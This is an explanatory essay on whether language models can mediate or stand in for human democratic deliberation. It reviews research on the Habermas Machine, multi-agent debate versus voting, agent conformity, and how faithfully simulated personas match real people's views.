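Deliberative democrats would rather correct mistaken views by letting people hear one another out before they decide. Language models can help people prepare, translate or take notes, but people have to do the reasoning themselves. They argue that a collective decision is legitimate because people gave and heard reasons for it. A change in an agent's position during a discussion doesn't change any person's mind, so an agreement among agents isn't binding on anyone.

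### Giving and hearing reasons

The political theorist Bernard Manin stated the first step in 1987, in a passage that *Automatic generation of DRI Statements* (2025) quotes. He argued that legitimacy comes from the process by which people form their will, "that is, deliberation itself", rather than from a will they already have. On this view, the average of the three budgets has little authority over A, B and C if they never discussed it. C might accept the same budget after hearing why A cares so much about the first priority and having a chance to object.

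Taken strictly, though, this premise rules out too much. Elections bind people who never discussed the candidates, and citizens' assemblies leave out almost everybody. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, point out that a public decision can affect far more people than took part in the discussion. More plausibly, deliberation is one source of a decision's legitimacy but not the only one. But that weaker premise allows procedures in which nobody deliberates, such as a vote under a published rule.

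### An agent's change of mind

If other agents persuade A's agent to give up some of A's 70 points, A has not heard the arguments and still wants all 70. Anthis and colleagues accept this point, since they let their agents describe such a shift only as what the person might think.

One objection to leaving deliberation to people is that human deliberation also produces views that most people don't hold. *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements* (Revel and Pénigaud, 2025) notes that a deliberative poll describes what the public would think if it had a better chance to consider the issue. If a few hundred participants can change their minds on behalf of millions of people, perhaps an agent can do the same for the person it represents.

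Participants in a deliberative poll are randomly sampled and hear the arguments themselves, so their changes of mind indicate how others would respond. A shift in an agent's position indicates this only if agents shift as their users would, and simulated publics have a poor record of matching real ones.

### Who is bound by the result

The conclusion does not follow from the two premises alone, because people can authorise others to act for them. A lawyer can sign a settlement that binds an absent client, and a person could likewise agree in advance to accept whatever their agent negotiates. However, the client can question the lawyer and hold them responsible for a mistake, while a user has no comparable remedy against an agent. One person's authorisation also can't bind people who never sent an agent.

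Revel and Pénigaud would not let AI systems make binding decisions even when real people supply all the opinions. They argue that a group has no single will independent of the procedure for finding it. The 23 voters for whom three respectable voting rules chose three different winners illustrate this. Revel and Pénigaud therefore want people to use AI summaries of public opinion as compasses that suggest directions, and they worry that officials and citizens will mistake a summary for the people's verdict. They retell Isaac Asimov's 1955 story *Franchise*, in which a computer briefly interviews one chosen voter each year and then decides who should run the country.

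### The cost of human deliberation

The practical objection to leaving deliberation to people is that it is slow and small in scale. Tessler, Evans and colleagues describe how the United States took 20 years to revise its rules for allocating donated kidneys. Patients, doctors and advocates took part in public consultations, and the resulting formula, which weighs ten variables, won wide praise.

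Fishkin calls the underlying problem a trilemma. A democratic process should give everyone an equal say, include as many people as possible, and have them think carefully, but it is hard to do all three. A mass vote is equal and inclusive but involves little careful thought. Online forums can include many people and host serious discussion, but organised groups may dominate them. A deliberative poll gives participants an equal say and has them think carefully, but it includes only a small sample of people.

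Defenders of human deliberation can reply that a machine could mediate while people still supply the opinions and judgments. The best-known attempt at this is the Habermas Machine.

### How the Habermas Machine works

Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, built the system at Google DeepMind to write statements that a divided group would endorse. It acts as a caucus mediator, meaning that it deals with each person privately. A round on one question takes about 15 minutes:

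1. Up to five people each write a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16, usually with their reasons.
2. A trained version of Chinchilla, an older model that Jarrett and colleagues also used, writes 16 candidate statements for the group.
3. A smaller reward model reads each person's opinion and predicts how that person would rank the 16 candidates.
4. The Schulze method combines the predicted rankings and picks a winner. Under this rule, near-identical statements cannot split the vote as the two floors of the Chinese restaurant did.
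5. The machine repeats this process to produce several winners. The participants then rank these themselves, and the same rule picks the group's favourite.
6. Each person privately criticises the favourite. The machine uses the critiques to write and select revised statements, and the participants rank those too. Finally, they choose between the first favourite and the revised one.

Like most reward models, this one uses the Bradley–Terry formula, but it makes a separate prediction for each person. Disagreement therefore remains until the voting rule resolves it, and anyone can see which rule is used.

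### Results

In total, 5,734 people in the United Kingdom took part in the research. The main comparisons were as follows:

| Comparison | Participants | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Machine's statement against a human mediator's | 439 | 56% preferred the machine's |
| Revised statement against the first one | 1,692 | 64% to 68% preferred the revised one |
| Agreement before and after the machine's mediation | 1,692 | Rose by about 8 percentage points |
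| Agreement before and after reading one another's opinions | 372 | No change |

The human mediators were ordinary participants with some training and the promise of a bonus, so the first result doesn't show that the machine is better than professional mediators. The machine's statements were also about 20% longer, but people endorsed them more strongly even after the researchers accounted for length.

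Agreement here means the gap, in percentage points, between the shares of a group on each side of a question. A group that splits four to one scores 60, and one that splits three to two scores 20. If nobody is neutral, one person in five joining the majority adds 40 points. An average rise of eight points is therefore equivalent to one such switch in every five discussions.

The machine's statements reflected minority views as well as the majority's. On average, 29% of a divided group held the minority view. In a numerical analysis of the texts, minority opinions had the same 29% weight in the first statements and 36% in the revised ones, so minorities apparently used their critiques well. Even so, support for the majority position grew more often than support for the minority position.

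The researchers also ran a virtual citizens' assembly with 200 people chosen to reflect the UK population. It met for an hour a week over three weeks, without the expert testimony that assemblies normally hear. Agreement rose there too.

These experiments tested groups of at most five. For 1,000 people, Tessler, Evans and colleagues suggest 100 virtual tables of ten. The machine would look for common ground at each table, then among clusters of ten tables, and finally among the ten clusters. Participants could check the statement at every level. However, Low and colleagues observe that AI mediation saves the mediator's time but not the participants'. If each of the 1,000 people spent 15 minutes on a question at the first level, that level alone would take 250 hours of their time.

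### Approval without conversation

People can approve of a text without having reasoned together. Flechtner argues that the Habermas Machine's results are "underdetermined" because they fit two explanations. The participants may have weighed one another's views and reached common ground, or the model may have found wording that was acceptable enough to everyone. Flechtner proposes using the Deliberative Reason Index, a survey measure of how consistently a group's members connect their reasons to their conclusions, to distinguish between these explanations.

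In *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, Palomo Hernández (2025) goes further and argues that the machine's design "relegates humans to a secondary role". *Computation and Deliberation*, published in Communications of the ACM, similarly argues that AI should strengthen the human and relational side of deliberation. Caucus mediation largely removes that side because the participants never talk to one another.

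The builders of the machine have a partial answer. They had 245 people write critiques and then compare revised statements from two versions of the machine, only one of which had seen the critiques. People preferred the statements from the version that had seen them. So participants were helping to shape the text, not just choosing between finished products as a customer does. In surveys, they often reported learning about other viewpoints and almost never reported feeling pressure to adopt one.

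The builders also emphasise that reading other people's opinions did not bring groups closer, whereas the machine's mediation did. This is good evidence that mediation has an effect, but it does not settle Flechtner's question, because people moved after reading a model's account of the group. The model may have explained each side's reasons better than the participants could, or it may have given people a comfortable position to join. A comparison with ordinary conversation would help, but none of the seven experiments had people talk to one another.

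Tessler and colleagues suggest in their 2026 paper that people may state their real views more readily in private mediation, where nobody can judge them. They acknowledge that it may build less trust and empathy than meeting face to face, which could matter when a group has to carry out what it agreed.

### Seven minutes with a chatbot

AI can also help before people meet. Li, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, tested a chatbot that asks questions and takes no side. They recruited people in the United States and assigned each to one of three policies: ending federal funding for public broadcasting, requiring Medicaid recipients to work, or letting police use live facial recognition in public.

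Everyone read a neutral briefing. Then, for seven minutes, some participants talked with the chatbot, others answered similar questions in writing, and the rest watched an unrelated video. The chatbot, which ran on Google's open model Gemma 4 31B, asked people what they knew, what they were assuming and how an opponent might reason. Afterwards, participants discussed the policy by text chat in groups of three. The final sample had 1,173 people in 391 groups.

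An LLM judge scored each relevant message on the Discourse Quality Index, which includes how well speakers justify their claims and whether they respect counterarguments. Groups that had used the chatbot scored 0.31 standard deviations higher than those that had watched the video, meaning about 62% of the chatbot groups scored above the typical video group. The chatbot groups also scored 0.27 standard deviations higher than groups that had reflected in writing, which did no better than the video groups.

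The benefit appeared in groups whose members disagreed at the start, where the lead over the video groups was 0.38 standard deviations. Groups without opposing views showed no clear difference, but there were only 88 of them across all three conditions, so a modest effect could have gone unnoticed.

The chatbot affected the timing of people's opinion changes more than their size. During the seven minutes, 30% of its users changed their rating of the policy, compared with 23% of those who wrote and 17% of those who watched the video. The video group then changed more during the discussion, and by the end the average change was almost the same in all three conditions. Li and colleagues take this as a sign that the chatbot did not systematically steer people. Most of the chatbot's early advantages in empathy and understanding had also faded by then, because the other participants caught up after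 talking to one another.

Like the measures Flechtner criticises, the index scores how people talk and not whether they reason together. Gemma 4 31B was both the chatbot and the judge, so the scores may be biased towards the kind of message the chatbot encouraged. The researchers did check the scores against a second model and against human readings of 108 messages.

The participants came from Prolific, a website that recruits people for paid studies. Dai (2026), in *Who is the public?*, reports doubts raised at a Berkeley workshop about how well such participants represent anyone else. This matters less when comparing randomly assigned groups than when measuring public opinion.

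The chatbot comes close to the limit of what Flechtner would allow. Flechtner accepts using language models for reflection prompts, summarising information, translation, logistics and moderation. But in Flechtner's view, a model stops being a mere tool when users start treating it as a conversation partner they might convince. People did converse with this chatbot, although it gave them no position to argue against.

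### Should a system aim at agreement?

Tessler, Bakker and colleagues trained the Habermas Machine to maximise endorsement. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports Volpe's objection that this misreads Habermas. Volpe argues that, for Habermas, discussion presupposes consensus but should not be organised around reaching it.

The machine's builders reply that "common ground" need not mean full agreement. A statement could record that the group agrees on one point and disagrees on another, and so set the agenda for a vote or a negotiation. This is a sensible aim, but a system that maximises approval will produce such a statement only if people prefer it to one that glosses over the disagreement. Tessler and colleagues themselves warn that optimising for endorsement in large groups might yield short, bland statements. Anthis and colleagues turned to budgets because of a similar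 problem.

Some newer systems treat disagreement as a result worth reporting. Mayoral-Macau, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *KITA AI*, describe one for government officials, designed around needs that United Nations staff and partners had expressed. Given a policy problem, it works in three main stages:

1. A language model proposes who is affected and creates an agent for each party, with a demographic identity and a set of values. Users can also specify these themselves.
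2. The agents make proposals and challenge one another. An objection has to quote the argument it attacks, and an agent that leaves an objection unanswered concedes the point. The program maps the arguments and works out from the map whether any proposal has the group's agreement.
3. The program writes reports that assess each surviving position by different standards, such as an ethical tradition or the UN's Sustainable Development Goals.

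If the agents fail to converge, officials get the competing positions, the reasons for them and the likely trade-offs. *EJAI* (2026) applies a similar idea to disputes over data centres. It gives two personas the same evidence, has the second respond to the first, and sets out the exchange in a table. Its benchmark checks whether the two positions stay distinct.

Both systems leave the decision to people, but agents still do the arguing. Disagreement or agreement between KITA AI's agents therefore doesn't establish public disagreement or consent. Mayoral-Macau and colleagues say that officials should not regard the output as a consultation with the population, and that a voice missing from the first stage can't be recovered later. They tried the system on past policy debates but report no measure of its accuracy or of whether it helped an official. For now, the system is best seen as a way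 to draw up questions to put to the people affected.

Preserving disagreement also creates a problem when a group has to act, because the group still needs a way to decide. *New Conditions for Philosophers to Catch the Wave of Citizen Deliberation* (2026) suggests asking whether any given process is expected to end in agreement or disagreement, whether participants accept either outcome as legitimate, and whether they have democratic means of reaching it.

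Meta-consensus is a more useful target than full agreement or a list of differences. The political scientists Simon Niemeyer and John Dryzek distinguish three forms of it. In the case of the privacy budget, A, B and C could accept that each of the four priorities reflects a legitimate value. They could also agree on relevant facts, such as whether existing law already covers the third priority. Finally, they could agree on which budgets deserve consideration, perhaps ruling out the pact that excludes C. They might still want different budgets, but they would all understand their disagreement and could settle it by a vote.

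### An assembly on the pace of AI

The case for human deliberation may be strongest when the decision is about AI companies themselves. In September 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI called for slowing the pace of AI development. Landemore and Tang (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, argue that the companies cannot simply agree to slow down, because each company fears its rivals and the American and Chinese governments fear each other.

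Landemore, a political scientist, and Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, compare the situation to a stag hunt. If all the hunters hold their positions, they catch a stag, but any of them can leave to catch a hare alone, and then the stag escapes. Suppose a hare is worth 1 and a share of the stag is worth 3. A hunter should stay only if the chance that all the others stay is above one in three. A hunter who is 70% confident that each of four others will stay can be only 24% confident that all four will, so even fairly trusting hunters will leave.

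Players in such a game can cooperate without being forced to, but they need assurance that the others will. Landemore and Tang say such assurance requires verification and a witness every side believes. Independent evaluators with access to the companies' systems could provide some of the verification. But if the companies hire the evaluators and define the risk thresholds, rival governments have little reason to trust the findings. Landemore and Tang therefore propose a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of both the companies and national governments.

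The proposal depends on the race being a stag hunt. If a company or government would rather win alone than slow down together, assurance that the others will slow down gives it no reason to stop. An assembly of ordinary people would also have to rely on the evaluators to inspect models. Still, language-model agents are unlikely to be as independent as the assembly, since the companies whose conduct is in question train most of the leading models. Moats and Ganguly (2025), in *Bringing AI participation down to scale*, reach a related conclusion after reviewing the ten projects that OpenAI funded on democratic input, and encourage forms of participation that start outside the technology industry.

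## Does discussion add anything to independent judgments?

A group can combine its members' separate judgments by voting or averaging, so discussion among agents is worthwhile only if it improves on that result. A fair test compares the group's answer after discussion to the combined answer of the same agents working separately, with equal computation for both. The negotiation-training experiment did not include this comparison, but several research groups have made it for multi-agent debate, mostly on questions with known correct answers.

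### A model in which debate changes nothing on average

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, describe an agent's belief as a set of counts, one for each possible answer. An agent with a count of 3 for X and 2 for Y answers X with probability 3/5. In each round, the agent reads its own and its peers' latest answers, and adds one to an answer's count each time that answer appears.

Suppose X is correct, and take the effect of a single peer who also answers X with probability 0.6:

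- If the peer answers X, the counts become 4 and 2, and the agent's belief in X rises to 4/6, about 0.67.
- If the peer answers Y, the counts become 3 and 3, and the belief falls to 0.5.

The expected belief is 0.6 × 4/6 + 0.4 × 3/6 = 0.6, the same as the starting belief. This holds for any number of peers and in every round, as long as the average belief of the agents that an agent reads equals its own. This kind of process is a martingale, like a gambler's fortune in a fair game.

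Voting does help in this model. If three agents each independently give the correct answer, X, with probability 0.6, the majority is right 64.8% of the time. If they then read one another's answers and vote again, the majority is right 64.2% of the time. Each agent's expected belief in X is still 0.6, but all three have read the same answers and so tend to be wrong together.

The theorem holds when the agents are identical and all read one another. It can fail when agents read only some of the others, as when three agents are arranged in a line and each reads only its neighbours. Its most important assumption is that agents only count answers, so an agent that reads a proof of X gains no more confidence in X than one that reads the answer X alone. People who favour debate expect better arguments to have more effect, which this model rules out. The theorem therefore describes what happens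 if reasons make no difference, and experiments have to establish whether they do.

Debate can help under other assumptions. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) cites the result alongside a theorem by Hu and colleagues that debate can beat the initial majority vote under certain conditions. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) keeps the counting model but gives more weight to confident answers. If more confident answers are more likely to be correct, the expected belief in the right answer then rises with each round.

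### Debate against voting on checkable questions

Choi and colleagues compared several forms of debate with a plain vote on seven benchmarks, using five copies of a small model. A single Qwen2.5-7B agent averaged 72% accuracy, the best form of debate 74%, and a plain vote 77%. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 62%, 70% and 72%. On four benchmarks, three GPT-4 agents scored within two points of a vote whether or not they debated.

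The researchers describe individual agents' accuracy as essentially flat across rounds, as the theorem predicts. That is true of most of their tests, but on formal logic the Qwen agents' accuracy fell from 49% to 40% over five rounds, so debate can apparently make agents less accurate.

They then changed the rules to favour correct answers. When an agent that reached the right answer had to keep it, the Qwen agents' average after five rounds rose from 71% to 83%. This requires knowing the right answer in advance, so they also tried two practical substitutes that work by making a debate more like a vote. In one, an agent kept its answer if it matched the previous round's majority. In the other, it adopted the majority's answer 30% of the time. These reached 75% and 76%, better than ordinary debate but below the 77% from voting at the start.

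*Beyond Symmetric Agents* (Ferreira, Liu and Zheng, 2026) reached much the same conclusion in a larger comparison of 23 open models on arithmetic, school mathematics, academic questions and common sense. One agent alone averaged 80.4%, and three agents debating for three rounds averaged 84.4%. But nine independent answers from the same model, combined by a vote, averaged 84.8%, so debate's gain over a single agent doesn't show that discussion helped. The debates also processed 3.4 times as many tokens (the words and word fragments that models read and write) because each agent reread its peers' messages.

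Training may make debate more effective. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) trained small models for debate, and debating then raised the accuracy of one mixed team by 5.0 points on average. The other experiments used models without such training, so they may underestimate what debate could achieve.

### What DeliberationBench compared

Kaushal and Singh (2026), in *DeliberationBench*, report a far larger gap. Choosing the best single response won 82.5% of comparisons, and the best deliberation protocol won 13.8%. The 270 questions tested factual knowledge, reasoning and specialist subjects, and all had reference answers.

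Five small models, including GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, each drafted an answer. In the winning method, the stronger GPT-4o read all five drafts and picked one. In the debate method, agents defended the drafts in opening statements, rebuttals and closing arguments before GPT-4o picked a winner. Two simpler methods, in which GPT-4o-mini ranked or scored the drafts, had win rates of 3.2% and 0.6%.

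GPT-4o also judged the final comparison, so the winning method submitted drafts that the same judge had already rated best. When Claude 3.5 Haiku judged instead, its verdicts matched GPT-4o's 68.4% of the time. The four percentages sum to about 100, which suggests they are shares of a single tally rather than separate win rates against the same opponent.

Debate used 15,884 tokens per question and choosing the best draft used 6,400, so a lack of computation doesn't explain why debate lost. All four protocols picked from the same five drafts, and none let an agent revise its draft after reading the others. The result suggests that a capable judge should read the drafts directly instead of listening to their advocates, but it provides little evidence on whether agents can improve one another's answers.

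### Teams of different models

The best evidence for debate comes from teams whose members differ. Zhang and colleagues, who recommended using a few agents with independent knowledge, ran debates among five different models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. On formal logic, a vote with one answer from each model was right 61.9% of the time, and the best debate was right 71.4% of the time. Debate also beat this vote on the other five benchmarks, by 1 to 4 points.

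Much of debate's advantage disappeared when each model could answer five times before the vote. Voting then reached 70.8% on formal logic, and debate kept a lead of one to two points on a few of the other tests. Ferreira and colleagues found that 80 teams of three different models scored 1.04 points lower after debating than when the same models voted using the same number of independent answers. *M3MAD-Bench* (2026) found that mixed teams seldom beat the best team made up of a single model.

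Still, mixed teams overturned 63.7% of wrong initial majorities during discussion, compared with 42.9% for teams of identical agents. Nearly all of the benefit came from the first exchange of answers, so there is little reason to run long debates.

Zhang and colleagues also prove that neither voting nor debate can produce more information than the agents hold between them. Discussion can add the most when each agent knows something the others don't. It could therefore help delegate agents, since each has interviewed a different person. However, a single model could also read all the interviews, as the one in the DeepMind experiment did.

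### Agents that could not hear one another

Most of these tests used factual questions. In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, Jang, Min and colleagues (2026) tested discussion on policy choices, such as whether environmental policy should rely first on stronger penalties or on voluntary efforts. They gave six recent models, including GPT-6-sol and Claude Haiku 5.5, the personas of Korean citizens. Six agents, three on each side, each spoke once per round for three rounds. A private survey recorded each agent's position before the discussion and after every round.

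Agents replied to one another's points during the discussions, and 41% to 50% of them changed sides, depending on the model. When the researchers repeated the exercise as a "sealed monologue", in which each agent saw only its own earlier statements, 39% to 44% still changed sides. In five of the six models, the average number of agents on each side at the end differed by less than half an agent between the two conditions.

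In another control, agents answered the survey again without saying anything in between. This changed between 5% and 30% of answers, depending on the model (16% for GPT-6-sol), but left the groups close to an even split. So the agents moved towards one side mainly when they wrote out arguments, even if no other agent read them.

The averages may understate what discussion adds, because deliberation is meant for divided questions and this experiment had few of them. On all but one question, GPT-6-sol's personas had leaned heavily to one side in the initial survey, and most groups ended close to unanimity with or without a discussion. The exception was the question about environmental penalties, where an average of 2.50 agents out of six favoured penalties after a discussion and 1.95 after monologues. That gap is only about half an agent, but it is the largest for this model on any question.

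Agents rarely changed sides when they were reminded of their starting position. When the first prompt included one line stating the side an agent had chosen, the share of GPT-6-sol agents that changed sides fell from 48% to 0%. In the other models it fell to between 1% and 15%. A delegate agent whose instructions describe its user's views would probably behave more like the reminded agents. It would represent its user more faithfully, but agents that never change position gain nothing from one another's reasons.

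### The same argument under four labels

Jang and colleagues also tested whether agents respond to an argument or to its source. They built 498 agents from the records of people surveyed for a Korean deliberative poll on whether to finish building two nuclear reactors. Each agent read an argument against its current position. They changed the label giving the argument's source while keeping the text the same.

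| Label on the argument | GPT-6-sol agents that switched sides | Range across six models |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own last turn | 92.6% | 80.7–92.6% |
| No label | 74.5% | 36.1–91.0% |
| An expert | 33.5% | 14.7–76.3% |
| Another participant | 18.1% | 9.8–57.0% |

In every model, fewer agents switched when the argument was labelled as another participant's than when it had no label. An agent that weighed only the reasons would respond the same way under all four labels. Discounting a stranger's opinion somewhat is reasonable, and an agent may take a statement labelled as its own as a sign of which side it is on. But if a label can change the switching rate by a factor of four or more, the quality of the argument cannot be the main reason these agents switch.

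### Re-answering, conformity and persuasion

An agent may change its answer because it reconsidered, because others disagreed with it, or because their reasons convinced it. Hao, Wu and colleagues separated these causes in *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026). Five GPT-4o agents answered 4,900 multiple-choice questions. When they disagreed on a question, each agent answered it again under three conditions: alone, after seeing the others' answers, and after seeing their answers and reasons. This gave 5,200 cases.

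In 1,923 of the 5,200 cases (37%), the agent changed its answer with no information from its peers. Among the 3,277 cases that were stable in this control, the agent adopted a peer's answer 960 times (29.3%) after seeing only the answers, which Hao and colleagues define as conformity. In another 487 cases, the agent kept its answer after seeing only its peers' answers and changed it only when it also saw their reasons, which comes closest to persuasion.

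| What changed the answer | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Wrong to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconsidering alone | 727 | 452 | 744 |
| Seeing peers' answers | 349 | 295 | 316 |
| Seeing peers' reasons as well | 146 | 166 | 175 |

Conformity was slightly more likely to correct an error than to cause one, which makes sense because a peer's answer is evidence even without an explanation. Persuasion caused a few more errors than it corrected. The table leaves out cases where reasons reinforced a peer's answer that would have changed the agent's mind anyway, so it doesn't show the full effect of reasons.

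Individual accuracy on the disputed questions rose from 42.2% when agents reconsidered alone to 45.9% when they saw each other's full reasons. But the majority vote was right on 77.35% of all 4,900 questions in both conditions, because exchanging full reasons corrected 107 majority answers and made another 107 wrong. The exchange also used 57% more tokens.

These rates vary widely between models. On the same benchmark, DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed 12% of its answers when reconsidering alone, and Qwen3-Plus changed 74%. Without this control, researchers could easily mistake changes that would have happened anyway for effects of discussion.

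In *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) studied when agents change their minds by interrupting them right after they had read their peers' messages and making them answer at once. Of the Qwen3.5-9B agents that went on to change their answer in a debate, 65.4% already gave the new answer when interrupted, compared with 22.3% of those that changed their answer while reflecting alone. The explanation an agent then wrote often justified a choice it had already made. The peers' reasons it had just read may have convinced it, so this result doesn't prove that agents merely copy each other.

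The debates in this study improved accuracy by about one point over an initial vote in two of the three models, and by less in the third. All three agents also agreed on a wrong answer more often with debate than with reflection, by 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points. In longer debates, three agents eventually provided little more independent evidence than one. A user who takes unanimity as a sign of reliability would be misled more often after a debate than before it.

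### Questions without an answer key

The counting model also applies to value questions, because its arithmetic doesn't depend on which answer is correct. Suppose five agents discuss whether the young parent should get the last ventilator. Four start with counts of 4 for yes and 1 for no. The fifth speaks for someone who disagrees and starts with 1 for yes and 4 for no. The average belief in yes is 0.68. After every agent has read all five answers, the expected average is unchanged, but the fifth agent's expected belief in yes has risen from 0.2 to 0.44.

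On a factual question, this would be harmless if the group's answer stayed the same. Here the fifth agent has moved more than halfway towards indifference even though the person it represents hasn't changed their mind. A vote before the discussion would have recorded that person's dissent.

The advantages of voting don't fully carry over to questions about values either. Voting over many answers from one model helps with arithmetic because random errors cancel out. On the ventilator question, it only gives a more precise reading of that model's own leanings. The result can reflect collective values only if the votes come from different people, or from agents that represent them accurately. Similarly, picking the best of five drafts depends on how the judge defines "best", and in DeliberationBench the judge would have been GPT-4o.

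In one of the benchmarks that Choi and colleagues used, models pick which of two chatbot responses people had judged more helpful and less harmful, which is close to a question about values. A vote among the small models was right about half the time, no better than guessing, and debate made little difference. GPT-4 did slightly better, at 56% with a vote and 55% to 56% with debate. Combining answers can't improve accuracy much if the agents can't predict what people prefer.

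Discussion could still help by bringing together facts that different agents hold. Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Deliberative Illusion* with 710 everyday moral disputes and 1,044 questions about the news. They gave each agent some of the relevant facts and a starting position, then tracked which facts appeared in each round's messages. By the third round, GPT-4.1 agents discussing the news mentioned only about 30% of the facts that mattered most to the issue. Gemini 3 agents mentioned 62% to 65%, and Qwen 3.5 agents about 71%.

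These figures probably overstate the loss, because a fact can influence a conclusion without appearing in the last message. But a reader who sees only the final round, or an agent that joined late, would miss much of what the group knew at the start. Keeping a shared list of facts outside the conversation seems safer than relying on agents to repeat them.

The experiments on contested questions also gave the agents fixed positions to choose between. In the ventilator negotiation, the agents made progress by finding a plan that neither side had started with, which a vote between the two patients could not have produced. A single model asked to propose compromises might have produced it. Comparing that model's proposals with those of negotiating agents would test discussion better than counting how many agents change sides.

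## Do agents hold the views of the people they stand for?

A vote or discussion among agents can reflect a group's values only if the agents start with the group's views and keep them when others argue against them. Some researchers test whether a set of agents has the same spread of opinion as a population, and some test whether an agent can predict what a particular person would choose. Others assign an agent a view and test whether it keeps that view when challenged.

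Agents can pass one of these tests and fail another. Suppose 60 people out of 100 favour a law and 40 oppose it. If all 100 agents favour it, 60 of them match their person, but no agent represents the opposition. If 60 agents favour it and 40 oppose it, the overall split is right, but pairing agents with people at random would produce only about 52 matches. Agents that match both the individual views and the overall split could still abandon those views once a discussion starts.

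### Simulated publics

Before running the discussions and sealed monologues described earlier, Jang and colleagues checked whether their personas started out with realistic opinions. They used 640 invented Korean personas, with equal numbers for every combination of sex, age group, education and region. Each persona chose between two positions on each of eight policy questions from two national surveys, one on the environment and one on the low birth rate.

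The share of GPT-6-sol personas choosing a position differed from the survey result by 31 percentage points on average. For the other five models, the average difference was 23 to 31 points. On housing, 98% of GPT-6-sol personas wanted looser income limits on home loans instead of more homes reserved for newlyweds and families with children, compared with 53% of survey respondents.

The differences between demographic groups were no better. In 110 comparisons between two groups, such as men and women, the personas got the direction of the difference right 49 times and reversed it 51 times. (The rest were ties.)

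Personas from the same demographic group also gave very similar answers. In the original environmental survey, people picked their first and second choices from eight or nine options. Two people of the same sex, age group, education and region gave an identical pair of answers 4% to 8% of the time, while two GPT-6-sol personas matched on the same traits did so 46% to 47% of the time. A discussion among these personas would include demographic groups such as older rural women, but probably not the people who disagree with others in their group.

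The wording of the questions doesn't explain the mismatch. When the personas answered the original questionnaire, with all its options, the average gap was still 31 points on the seven questions that allowed a comparison.

Adding detail to the personas helped only up to a point. GPT-6-sol's answers differed from the survey results by 41 points with no persona and by 39 when it was told to be a Korean citizen. Adding sex, age, education and region reduced the gap to 30 points. Adding a full life story as well left the gap at 31, but it changed some answers greatly. Support for putting renewable-energy technology ahead of recycling technology fell from 76% to 12%, compared with 51% in the survey.

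This result counts against simulated publics, but we can infer little from it about richer information on real people. The life stories were invented, so they could not contain evidence of what any actual Korean thinks about recycling.

### The Shin-Kori replay

Jang and colleagues also took the agents they had built from the Korean nuclear poll through the same stages as the poll. The real poll took place in 2017 and concerned the reactors Shin-Kori 5 and 6. The organisers surveyed the panel before it received any information, after it had studied the arguments, and again after a three-day discussion.

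Among panel members who chose a side, support for resuming construction was 57.0% at first, 59.3% after the study materials and 59.2% after the session. Over the same period, the undecided share of the whole panel fell from 35.8% to 3.3%, so many members made up their minds even though the balance between the sides barely changed.

Each agent had the age, sex, province, occupation and party of a real respondent. The agents chose a side, read short summaries of both sides' arguments, chose again, and then discussed the question in groups of six for three rounds.

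| | Resume, before information | Resume, after reading | Resume, after discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real panel | 57.0% | 59.3% | 59.2% |
| GPT-6-sol | 47.0% | 41.0% | 44.2% |
| GPT-6-luna | 69.5% | 63.3% | 45.0% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 43.2% | 38.6% | 49.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1 | 28.7% | 34.0% | 30.6% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 51.4% | 34.7% | 36.9% |
| Qwen-3.8-flash | 89.0% | 61.4% | 43.0% |

All six models ended with a majority for halting construction, whereas the panel had recommended resuming it. When asked directly, without a persona, all six correctly gave the panel's recommendation. To test whether recall of the real result affected the replay, the researchers repeated it with a fictional plant name, and no model came more than two points closer to the panel.

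Where two groups of real respondents differed by more than five points at the start, the models ordered them correctly in 17 to 21 of 21 comparisons. They did far better here than on the national surveys, perhaps because these records included each person's party. But they still misjudged the level of support within a group by 10 to 32 points on average.

The replay was a harsh test in some respects, because the real session had expert presentations, question-and-answer sessions and moderators, while the agents had only two summaries of about 340 Korean characters each. These differences may explain some of the mismatch after the discussion, but not the mismatch in the first column, which was measured before anyone had read or said anything. At that point, only Claude Haiku 5.5 was statistically indistinguishable from the panel.

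### Predicting one person's choices

Models represent a person more accurately when they have information about how that person thinks, or about how similar people choose. Gudiño-Rosero compares the predictions from the Brazilian election experiment (about 77% correct for the best model) with a "bundle rule", which assumes that people on the left always pick proposals from Lula's programme and people on the right always pick Bolsonaro's. The six language models beat this rule in 21 of 24 comparisons. When both proposals came from the same candidate, the rule could not predict a choice, but the models were still right 65% to 77% of the time.

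So the models learned more than party loyalty. Some of what they learned may have been which proposals were popular, because their training included other participants' choices among the same 67 proposals. They were also more accurate for liberals than for conservatives, and for people with a college education than for those without one.

The most encouraging evidence comes from long interviews. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an AI interview 1,052 US adults for about two hours each, starting with their life stories. The participants also answered surveys. In the current version of the study, Claude Opus 5.5 predicted each person's answers to 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running study of American attitudes, without having seen that person's answers to them.

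| Basis for the prediction | Answers matched |
|---|---|
| The sample's most common answer | 59.3% |
| Demographic facts | 60.4% |
| Interview | 69.4% |
| Other survey answers | 69.3% |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The same person's answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

The last row matters because people don't answer consistently, and no one can expect an agent to agree with a person much more often than that person does. Demographic facts were barely more useful than guessing the most popular answer. The interview and surveys together closed about two thirds of the remaining distance to people's own consistency. (An earlier version of the study reported 85% accuracy, but this was the agents' accuracy divided by people's consistency, and not the share of answers they got right.)

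Richer information also reduced the flattening. The spread of the simulated answers was 70% of the real spread with demographic facts alone and 87% with interviews and surveys. The difference in accuracy between people of different incomes shrank from 3.7 points to 2.6. If agents are less accurate for poorer people, those people have a weaker voice in collective decisions even when everyone has one agent.

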